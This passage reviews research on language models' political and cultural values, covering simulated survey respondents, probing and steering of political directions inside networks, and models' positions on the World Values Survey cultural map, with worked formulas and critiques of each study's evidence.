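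The researchers supplied the departures from the party line, so this success doesn't show that the models have learned how real opinions fit together. With Qwen, most of the improvement remained when the researchers skipped the written descriptions and applied the same departures directly to the answer probabilities. With Gemma, applying them directly hardly helped, so that model did contribute something by turning the descriptions into coherent answers. All three surveys are American, and a country with many parties may need a different design. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) pursues a similar idea across countries by describing people's values instead of only their demographics.

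Correlations between simulated answers can also follow the wrong pattern, whatever their strength. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 175 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers computed each question's average answer in ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, and correlated the questions across the groups. They did the same with simulated answers and compared the two tables of correlations. Two random halves of the real data agreed at 0.999. Agreement with the real data was 0.158 for persona prompts and 0.090 for a model fine-tuned on posts from online communities for each group, even though the fine-tuned model matched the answers to single questions better.

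The study used one small model, Phi-3 Mini. It compared averages across ten overlapping groups, so it doesn't describe relationships within individuals. But *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch in four other model families, whose answers agreed well with the survey on average but had different correlations between questions.

Simulated experts show similar problems. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models answer as 277 professional philosophers, based on their specialisms and academic backgrounds. The real philosophers' answers to a typical question had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the simulated ones. The models' answers were also more strongly correlated across topics than the real ones, partly because simulated specialists in the same field gave similar answers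 even where real specialists did not.

Shi and Haupt also conclude that philosophical disagreement falls along different axes in the models than in people, but the evidence for this is weaker. The real philosophers had answered only 19% of the 100 questions on average. If they skipped questions independently, only about ten of them answered both questions in a typical pair, far too few for a precise correlation. Fine-tuning one model on an earlier survey of philosophers brought its correlations closer to the real ones but reduced the variance of its answers by a third. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated respondents with more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science, and reports that the simulated respondents had similar average views but were more coherent.

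### Moral instructions and political scores

A prompt can also move a model's political scores without mentioning politics. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a completed moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected a particular value, and told them that the answers described their own outlook. Each model then took the Political Compass test, which scores both axes from −10 to 10. The table shows the average difference in scores between endorsing and rejecting each value. Positive numbers mean a shift to the economic right or towards authoritarianism.

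| Moral value | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Duty-based ethics | −1.49 | −0.68 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 |

All seven shifts point either to the libertarian left or to the authoritarian right. One diagonal line through the compass accounts for about 88% of their combined squared length, compared with closer to 50% for shifts in random directions. But care and fairness move the economic score more than the social one, while loyalty, authority and purity mainly move the social score. In the models' answers, moral and political views are therefore linked along something close to a single axis, with a smaller second distinction between economic and social questions.

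The size of the shifts is partly due to the design. The comparison is between opposite extremes, and someone who rejects care as a value would be a very unusual person. The moral questionnaire and the Political Compass also cover some of the same topics, such as obedience and sexual morality, so part of the social shift may be the same opinion measured twice.

For six of the seven values, models' answers shifted more when they were predicting the answers of another person with a given moral outlook than when the prompt assigned that outlook to the model itself. For all seven, the answers shifted most when the prompt cast the model as a political strategist choosing answers to appeal to a voter with that outlook.

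### A picture of people

An analysis of simulated people shows which opinions a model associates with a label such as "conservative" or "Nigerian", not which opinions it expresses when the prompt gives no such label. A model that assumes people always follow their party can produce simulated people who differ along only one axis, whatever opinions it expresses without a label.

The model's default answers may still influence its characters, but shifting every character's answers on an issue by the same amount would not change the correlations between issues. The characters can therefore show a strong left–right axis with almost any default position.

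Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a good example because Chen and colleagues and Aldahoul and colleagues both tested it. When it answered as an American voter with no stated party, it was liberal on government spending and conservative on guns. But when it played Americans with stated political views, those views explained far more of its answers than they do of real people's answers.

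## Is there one political direction inside the network?

Researchers have found a direction in the activations of several open models that separates liberal from conservative text, and shifting the activations along it changes the opinions the model writes. This does not show that the models have a single left–right axis, which questionnaires have not clearly established either, because the usual method for finding such a direction returns exactly one, however many dimensions the network uses to represent politics. Studies that look for several directions find that they overlap but are not identical.

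### What a probe can show

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as lists of numbers, often thousands of them. A direction is one fixed way of changing these numbers together. To find a political direction, researchers give the model texts whose political position y they already know, record the activations x, and fit a linear probe, which predicts the position as a weighted sum:

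ŷ = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

One common method, ridge regression, picks the weights θ that minimise

Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The researchers then test the probe on texts it was not fitted to. If its predictions for those texts are accurate, θ is a candidate for the model's political direction.

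A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports probe accuracies between 68.3% and 96.7%, but always giving the more common answer would have scored between 51.7% and 90.0%. On a 60-item test, a probe with 96.7% accuracy would get only four more answers right than a 90% baseline.

A probe that easily beats its baseline shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) investigates this distinction with moral dilemmas. Steering is a more direct test of whether the model uses the information.

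Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions u and v agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It also predicts the side effects of steering. If both directions have length 1, adding αu to the activations changes the reading along u by α and the reading along v by

v · (x + αu) − v · x = α cos(u, v)

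If the directions for taxes and abortion have a cosine of 0.3, pushing the network's activations one unit to the right on taxes also pushes them 0.3 units to the right on abortion. This prediction is exact only at the layer where the push happens, because later layers can amplify or cancel it. A cosine of 0.3 is much larger than chance would typically produce, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space usually have a cosine of about 0.016 in size.

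### A direction learned from lawmakers

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three models with about seven billion parameters, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the 2019–21 Congress and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and supplied its opening words, "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at the end of those words and trained probes to predict the politician's main DW-NOMINATE score, which comes from roll-call votes.

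The researchers fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between words (Llama 2 has 1,024). The best probe in each model predicted the ranking of politicians left out of the fitting with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.86, and many probes in the middle layers reached about 0.8. When the researchers shuffled the scores among politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes were barely better than linear ones, and slightly worse in Mistral.

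Party membership probably accounts for most of this success. Suppose the two parties are equally large and don't overlap, which is close to the truth for recent Congresses. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random would then have a rank correlation of 0.75. More generally, the correlation is 0.75 + 0.25w, where w is the rank correlation within each party. A score of 0.86 implies a w of about 0.44, so the probes capture some of the differences within parties, but much less reliably than the difference between them. (If they sometimes confuse the parties, w could be higher.)

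The models might also have memorised the scores of famous politicians. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts in the voice of 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by politically balanced panels. The direction therefore isn't specific to lawmakers, but it could still be a direction for the two party camps, since many outlets also belong to one.

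The researchers then added the probes' directions to the activations of up to 96 heads while the models wrote essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays' slant, and its ratings closely matched those of human raters. With 64 or more heads, the strength of the intervention correlated with slant at 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. It therefore accounted for 37% of the variation in slant in Llama 2's essays and about 15% in the others'. The effect went in the expected direction on every issue, but it was most reliable on immigration and abortion and weaker on free speech and trust in science. The intervention also shifted the slant of essays about a 2023 car workers' strike that took place after Llama 2's training data ended.

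None of these results can show that the network has only one political dimension. DW-NOMINATE's main score is a single number per politician, and a probe trained on a single number returns a single direction. Suppose a network represents economic and social views along two perpendicular directions. Politicians in a polarised Congress tend to be on the same side of both, so the best predictor of their score is roughly the diagonal between the two directions, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A probe would find this diagonal and predict the leanings of politicians and newspapers well, and steering along it would change essays on both taxes and abortion, even though the network represents the two kinds of view separately. Non-linear probes wouldn't reveal the second dimension either, because it is also linear.

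Kim and colleagues themselves warn that a single line may describe less polarised countries poorly.

### Four directions in place of one

Researchers need labels on several dimensions to find more than one. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 10,000 statements on 17 topics and labelled them on the four dimensions of the 8Values quiz: equality versus market, global versus national outlook, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They then looked for a direction matching each dimension in eight open models with one to eight billion parameters.

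They used three methods: subtracting the average activation of right-leaning statements from that of left-leaning ones, taking the first principal component of the activations, and training a linear probe. At the best layer, the average accuracy at telling left from right within a dimension was 92–96% for probes, 64–92% for differences of averages, and 50–84% for principal components, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%.

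When Hu and colleagues plotted one layer of Llama 3 8B on two principal components, "market" statements, which they label right-leaning, mixed with "liberty" statements, which they label left-leaning. They call this a confound, but the mixing is a mistake only if left and right are the correct categories, since libertarians hold both views consistently. A two-dimensional plot also leaves out thousands of dimensions in which the statements may be far apart.

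Similarities between the directions changed with depth. At layer 8, the directions for equality and authority correlated at 0.85, so steering towards economic equality there would also have pushed strongly towards authority. At layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. (The study's text names this pair, but the caption of the corresponding chart lists no economic concept, so the figures may describe a different one.)

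Hu and colleagues conclude that the network separates political concepts that are initially mixed together as it processes text. The evidence for this is weak, because both figures come from principal components, the least accurate of the three methods. In an early layer, the first principal component could reflect wording or sentence length, so two such directions can be nearly parallel for reasons unrelated to politics. The later figure may then mean only that the directions had become political by layer 28.

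The comparison with a single left–right probe is more informative. That probe did reasonably well on statements like those in its training data but worse on questions from other political quizzes, while the specialised probes stayed accurate. Some of their advantage in the dimension-by-dimension test comes from the researchers choosing which probe to apply to which questions, which gave the specialised probes extra information. The researchers also tested every specialised probe on the questions from all four dimensions together. A probe trained only on economics can do well on that test only if its direction also carries information about the other dimensions, so the specialised probes' good results are as much a sign that the dimensions overlap as that they are separate.

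Steering worked best in the middle layers. A moderate push to the economic right made Mistral 7B praise inherited wealth, and a slightly stronger one produced a string of repeated phrases. The main experiments steer economic directions and test the effect on economic statements, so they can't show how far the same push moves opinions on authority or tradition.

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on this. Prompts that framed a question towards one end of an economic or social axis tended to move models on the other axis too. This would happen if the economic and social directions inside the network had a positive cosine, but it would also happen if the model had learned how a typical conservative answers, and the study does not identify the mechanism.

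### The language of two parties

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used party instead of ideology to label 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B named the author's party correctly 64.4% of the time. Probes on its later layers did much better, as measured by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one (chance is 0.5). Probes on the first five layers scored between 0.53 and 0.70, while those on layer 14 scored above 0.92 and those on layer 18 about 0.94.

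The direction from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one scored only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but a single dimension can produce it too. Suppose one number in the activations is p + t and another is t, where p is +1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats, and t depends on the tweet's topic. On average the parties differ only in the first number, so the difference of averages points along it. If t is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5, this direction has an AUC of 0.71, because most of the variation along it comes from topic. A trained probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves p and separates the parties perfectly.

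The example also shows why a good probe can be a poor tool for steering. Moving along the probe's direction would raise the first number and lower the second, which would change the topic as well as the party.

Better evidence for several dimensions comes from sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into a few features from a large dictionary. Tam recovered most of the partisan signal at layer 18 with 64 active features out of 32,768 (0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activations). Five of the ten most heavily weighted features were recognisable party themes. One responded to Republican attacks on the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. The partisan direction is therefore at least partly a sum of narrower ones.

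Tam steered the model on 150 prompts. Steering it left made it complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, and steering it right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". But on repealing Obamacare, steering in either direction produced text against repeal. Removing the partisan component gave a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, while the completion about Medicare for All was still conservative. If all the model's partisanship lay on this one direction, removing it should have made every completion neutral. Tam suggests other partisan directions may remain, or later layers may rebuild what the intervention removed. Tam illustrates these patterns with selected completions, so it is hard to tell how often each occurs.

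Steering along this direction also affects more than policy positions. The model invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians and experts. Asked for good places to move to, it listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and places including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. A probe trained on party picks up whatever distinguishes the parties' language, including culture and geography, and steering along it can bring all of that into the answer.

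### Separating abortion from related issues

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replace the single direction with a subspace, a set of directions that together represent a concept. They give a model 200 sentences from both sides of a concept and measure how strong the activations are along each direction. A matrix called a conceptor then multiplies the component along each direction by

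γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

where σ is the strength along that direction and α sets how much the conceptor keeps. Strong directions pass through almost unchanged, and weak ones fade towards zero. Researchers can combine conceptors with operations that resemble logic. "Abortion and not LGBTQ rights", for example, keeps directions that are strong for abortion and weak for LGBTQ rights.

The overlap between two concepts is the average squared cosine between their ten strongest directions. It is 1 when the subspaces spanned by those directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was about 0.50 between abortion and LGBTQ rights, compared with about 0.19 between political leaning and sentiment (positive or negative tone).

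The researchers then gave the model 300 questions with four answers each: one about abortion, one about LGBTQ rights, one about both and one about neither. The abortion conceptor raised the average probability of the abortion answer from 0.20 to 0.25. Subtracting LGBTQ rights from the conceptor raised that probability to 0.27 and lowered the probability of the LGBTQ answer from 0.31 to 0.22. The two issues therefore share part of their representation but are at least partly separable, which would be impossible with a single political direction.

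But these subspaces may represent topics more than positions. Each conceptor pools sentences from both sides, so it captures what arguments for and against abortion have in common, such as words about rights, medicine and law. The test checks whether the model chooses an answer about abortion, not which side that answer supports. The subspaces for two issues could overlap because people discuss them in similar words, even if a model's positions on them were unrelated.

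Two random sets of ten directions in a model of this size would overlap by about 0.004, so even an overlap of 0.19 is far above chance. Some of the overlap is probably not specific to either concept, because the method doesn't subtract the average activation, which is similar for most English text. One direction common to both sets would contribute 0.1 by itself.

### From political issues to values in general

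Directions for quite different concepts also overlap. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in the Gemma 3 models. They worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before any layer processes it. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposite words, subtracted the embedding of the word at one end of the scale from that of its opposite, and averaged the differences. They then measured where 301 words fell along the 28 directions.

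Three principal components captured between 40% and 55% of the variance in these positions, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated and equally varied. The first component ran from bad to good, and the others resembled vividness and activity. These are close to the dimensions that psychologists have found in people's ratings of words since the 1950s. The cosine similarities between the 28 directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in a survey of Americans.

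Many of the cosines were small, either below 0.05 or between 0.1 and 0.3. But many small overlaps can produce large components if they form a consistent pattern, as with the weak correlations between survey questions.

The overlaps affect behaviour. When Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word along one scale, for instance making "winter" more beautiful, the model also rated it differently on other scales, such as kindness. This side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions, and averaged about ten percentage points for the most similar pairs in the smallest model.

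In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found the same pattern in the middle layers of Llama models, where most steering takes place. They applied the component analysis directly to 32 directions, which is a harder test than applying it to the positions of words along them. Three components explained more than 45% of the variance in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33% in one with 70 billion. Steering had much smaller side effects in the larger model, but its intended effects were also much smaller, so the larger model's concepts aren't necessarily more separate.

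Neither study shows where politics fits. The original survey had a liberal–conservative scale, but the 2025 study left it out because people's ratings varied too much. Moral approval may well affect a political probe, especially one trained on text in which each side praises its own policies. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya found a similar effect on grammar. Some models' representation of whether a sentence is grammatical depended too heavily on whether its content was moral, and removing the direction for morality corrected this.

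### Do value conflicts share an axis?

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) directly tests whether a direction learned from some value conflicts applies to others. It uses values that developers want an assistant to balance, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, privacy and autonomy. For example, a user's request for instructions on knocking down a wasp nest sets helpfulness against harmlessness. A system instruction tells the model which value to put first, and another language model scores how well each response preserves the two values.

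Che and Wu assume that each value i has a number λᵢ, its loading, on a shared axis a. The direction for a conflict between values i and j is then

wᵢⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ) a

If the statistical model holds, the loadings of honesty and privacy, learned from other conflicts, are enough to predict which of the two a response will favour. Across five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, predictions for conflicts left out of the fitting had an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.81.

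This is limited evidence of composition, because AUC depends only on how a probe ranks responses, and with a single axis the loadings can only reverse that ranking. A successful prediction therefore means that the shared axis carries information about the new conflict and that the loadings identify the correct end. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, the AUC was 0.93 even though the loadings for honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007.

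The axis worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, where it predicted almost as well as probes trained on those conflicts. It worked less well when two protective values conflicted, such as fairness and privacy. The cosines between the shared axis and the directions for individual conflicts follow the same pattern. They ranged from 0.33 to 0.65 for the main set's conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, and from 0.00 to 0.32 in absolute value for conflicts between protective values. Squaring the cosines gives the share of each direction that lies on the axis, which is 11–42% for the first group and at most about 10% for the second. Even where the shared axis predicts well, most of each direction lies off the axis, although some of that remainder is estimation error.

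Adding a second axis helped little in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. However, the comparison used five conflicts from a set of ten, and nine of those ten involve helpfulness or autonomy. It therefore barely tested the protective conflicts, where a second axis would be most useful.

Steering gave a similar result in Qwen2.5 7B. On eight conflicts, directions built without data from the conflict being tested shifted the balance between its two values by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions trained on that conflict shifted it by 59.0, and random directions by 3.2. The axis may represent something like doing what the user wants rather than protecting someone. Most of its predictive power remained after Che and Wu removed a direction for refusal, so it is more than a tendency to refuse.

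### One axis, a family or a subspace

Correlated directions can easily look like a single axis. Suppose a network has four directions, for taxes, abortion, trade and policing, with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair. Their first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4, or 47.5%, of their total squared length, by the same formula as for equally correlated survey questions. Pushing one unit along this component moves each issue by √0.475, or 0.69, of a unit, while pushing one unit along the direction for taxes moves the other three by only 0.3. A researcher who uses a general left–right direction would see all four issues respond strongly and might conclude that they share a single direction, though they are mostly separate.

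This family of directions best fits the evidence so far. It explains why a general direction steers essays on all nine of Kim and colleagues' issues but works better on some than others, why removing Tam's partisan direction leaves some partisanship behind, and why the side effects of steering rise with cosine similarity. A single axis can't easily explain the last two findings, because all the directions would then be parallel. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in 13 open models. Six moral systems, including utilitarianism and duty-based ethics, each had their own direction within a small shared subspace, but one system's direction could partly substitute for another's.

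Other studies point to at least two dimensions or leave the number open. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found that the directions for human values follow the circular order that Schwartz's theory predicts, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones apart. This arrangement needs at least two dimensions. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found one main direction for texts about the economy and one for texts about globalisation, each with left, centre and right roughly in order. But it analysed each topic separately, so it doesn't show how closely the two directions align.

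The number of dimensions the family fills is harder to determine because it depends on the layer and the data. For political leaning, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found the richest subspace in layers 15 to 24 of Gemma 2 2B. At layers where a concept was nearly one-dimensional, their method did no better than a single direction. Their measure of effective size gave between 191 and 198 directions for political leaning in three models. But the measure could not exceed 200, the number of sentences they used, so it mostly reflects the sample size. The language of the text may matter too. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) says the moral representations of English and Chinese text occupy a "shared but different" subspace.

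None of these studies has measured the cosines between a full set of political issues, which would be the most direct way to count the political directions. Researchers could train one probe on positions on taxes, another on abortion and another on trade, using writers from the same party so that the probes don't pick up party differences instead. They would also need two probes per issue, trained on separate texts, because errors in estimating the directions lower the cosines between them. If two probes for taxes have a cosine of only 0.6, then a cosine of 0.5 between taxes and abortion would mean that the network represents the two issues in nearly the same direction, while 0.1 would mean that the directions are mostly distinct. Steering the model along each issue's direction and measuring the change in its positions on the others would then show whether the overlaps affect what it writes.

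## Where do models fall on the World Values Survey's cultural map?

Researchers place models on the cultural map using two axes taken from human surveys, without testing how many axes a model has. Most models land on the self-expression side, often close to northern Europe or further toward self-expression than any country. They differ more on the traditional–secular axis. Changing the tone of the prompt can move some models as far as the distance between countries.

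### From ten answers to two coordinates

Tao, Viberg and colleagues set the pattern for this research in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024). They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten survey questions the map is based on. The prompt told the model to answer as "an average human being". For every model except GPT-3, they repeated the questions with nine similar phrases, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results.

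Turning ten answers into a position takes three steps. The researchers first standardise each answer, using the mean and standard deviation of human answers to the same question. They then multiply the standardised answers, zᵢ, by two sets of weights, w and v, which come from a component analysis of the human survey:

PC1 = Σ wᵢzᵢ  and  PC2 = Σ vᵢzᵢ

Finally, they rescale both sums to match the published map:

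x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular-rational values. The models' answers don't affect the weights, so they can't change what the axes measure.

A model that played the average survey respondent perfectly would give the average human answer to every question (z = 0) and land at x = 0.38 and y = −0.01. The GPT models landed far to the right of that point. If the prompt is taken literally, they portrayed the average human inaccurately. They may instead have given the answers they would give without any role, and the design can't distinguish between these explanations.

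### Close to Finland, far from Jordan

Tao and colleagues compared the models with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-4 Turbo was closest to the Netherlands (0.21) and GPT-3.5 Turbo to Sweden (0.24). GPT-4 was closest to Australia, but the distance was much larger (0.86).

All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. Later releases did not move steadily in either direction.

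The researchers also told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the real country from 2.42 to 1.57 and made its answers more accurate for 71% of countries. Jordan's error fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Finland's error was likely to rise somewhat, because the default answers left almost no room to improve, but it rose so much that GPT-4o portrayed Finns badly. A model whose default answers are close to a country's on the map therefore may not represent that country well when asked to.

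### The Economist's 25 models

In June 2026 The Economist gave the survey to 25 frontier models. The blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) reproduces charts and long extracts from The Economist's article. Most models fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map, generally with more extreme scores than the Western democracies in that quarter. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly all countries.

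A model's developer did not reliably predict its position. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *AI Worldviews* (2026), points out that DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same Chinese company, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. DeepSeek R1 was almost in the same place as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were also close together, and were the furthest towards self-expression.

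The Economist also placed the models among American voters. It used questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the US electorate, and adapted the political scientist Lee Drutman's method for scoring economic and social views. The models were much closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model. The Grok models were nearer the centre on economics but as socially liberal as the others.

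Grok is therefore traditional on one chart and socially liberal on the other, because the charts use different questions. The map's traditional–secular axis depends heavily on questions about God, national pride and respect for authority, while the American questions cover topics such as affirmative action. A respondent can favour affirmative action and still attach great importance to religion, a combination that a single left–right score would hide.

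### How much of a position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how stable these positions are. They gave the ten questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese developers, and compared the models with 88 countries. Each model answered under ten phrasings in each of three tones. The standard prompts copied the original ones, the friendly prompts invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the "combative" prompts told it to answer directly and decisively. They also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds.

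For each model m and question q, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers across seeds, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. For GPT-4o-mini's answers to the question about signing petitions, these were 0.52, 0.45 and 0.54, which gives a ratio of about 1.8. Its answers varied more across seeds and prompts combined than the average answers varied across models.

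The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model–question pairs with enough valid answers, and exceeded 2 for 14. The median ratio was highest for the abortion question (1.38) and lowest for the autonomy index (0), which is about the qualities people want in children. The table gives each model's position in the standard tone.

| Model | x | y | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
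| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | none | none | 4 of 9 |

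The ratio is a strict test. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations, but independent errors partly cancel, so the combined standard deviation is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²). With that formula, about 37 pairs (roughly a third, instead of 42%) would still exceed 1. The ratio also describes a single answer, while each position in the table averages ten phrasings. If the errors are independent, averaging ten answers cuts the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

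Despite its name, the denominator, σ_culture, measures how much these 12 models differ from one another and contains no information about countries. If every model gave nearly the same answer to a question, even a little noise would produce a high ratio, although the group's position would be quite certain. A high ratio therefore makes it hard to rank the models against one another, but not necessarily hard to tell that they are all far from Jordan.

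The effect of tone is harder to dismiss, because averaging over phrasings in one tone doesn't remove it. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. Both alternative tones tended to push models towards self-expression and secular values. The combative tone had the largest average effect on the traditional–secular axis, moving models 0.51 units towards the secular end.

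Stability can also differ from question to question within one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the more stable models overall, but on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 alternative prompts produced a different answer from the first prompt. The answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes were probably small.

### Models that don't answer

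Two models have no position on the map because the projection requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion to any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT 7B, a model its developers trained further on Arabic text, gave none about national pride.

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the missing answers to safety training, which they say blocks the most value-laden questions. That explanation fits Llama well but AceGPT less well, because AceGPT also gave a usable answer to only 6 of the 30 prompts about its own happiness, a fairly uncontroversial topic. It may often have failed to follow the instruction to reply with a number. The question about pride in one's nationality is also an odd one to ask a model, since it has no nationality.

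Filling in missing answers would mean inventing data. To illustrate, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT the midpoint of the national pride scale, which put it at about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe but not near any Arab country. They don't treat this as a real position. Leaving out models that refuse is also a problem, because the remaining sample contains only models that give opinions.

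Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the measurement worse. In an earlier version of the test, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the survey's own question on how important God is. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. With the survey's original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

### Positions where no country is

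GPT-4o-mini's x value of 6.05 is far beyond any country's, and so are the y values of the two smaller Qwen models. Noise doesn't explain this, since GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 3B consistently fall outside the range of countries. They were the two most stable models in the study, both with a median ratio of 0.

A major reason a model can land beyond every country on the map is that it is plotted as a single respondent, while each country is plotted as an average. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, GPT-4o-mini gave the highest possible answer, 10, whatever the prompt. Many people would also answer 10, but a country could average 10 only if everyone in it did. The same applies to the other questions, so a respondent who always picks the most self-expressive option will score higher on self-expression than any country.

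Nguyen and Ahmad's calculation exaggerates this effect. Tao and colleagues standardised answers against individual respondents, but Nguyen and Ahmad standardised them against national averages, which vary much less. If 24% of the variance in a question lies between countries, as Ibrahim and colleagues estimate for social liberalism, the standard deviation of national averages is √0.24, or 0.49, times that of individuals. An answer 1.5 standard deviations above the mean among individuals is then 3.1 above the mean among countries. Undoing the rescaling for GPT-4o-mini gives a PC1 of (6.05 − 0.38)/1.81, or 3.13. The model might therefore be fairly ordinary among individuals who lean strongly towards self-expression, even though it looks extreme among countries.

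The study may also place some models too far out on the map because of how it scored the post-materialism question. GPT-4o's answers to that question had a standard deviation of 1.14 across prompts. The survey's index runs only from 1 to 3, and 30 answers on that scale can't have a standard deviation above 1.02, so the study presumably used a wider scale.

Naming the nearest country gives very little information about a model that falls outside the range of real countries, because some country is always nearest, whether it is 0.2 units away or 3. If the most self-expressive country were at x = 4, it could be the nearest country to models at both x = 5 and x = 8, even though the second model would be much less like its people. A report of the nearest country should at least include the distance. As another safeguard, Greco and colleagues draw a rectangle around the area that real countries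 cover, so that readers can see which of their simulated characters fall outside it.

Which country a model is closest to also depends on the questions researchers choose. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) describes how the Toronto company Transformer Lab compared five models with Canadians and Americans. It used ten World Values Survey questions, chosen because the two publics differ most on them. The models were closer to Canadians overall, especially on immigration, national pride and confidence in government, but closer to Americans on religion and trust in other people. More questions about religion and trust could have made the same models look American. Claude refused every question unless the prompt assigned it a nationality, while Grok answered almost all of them without one.

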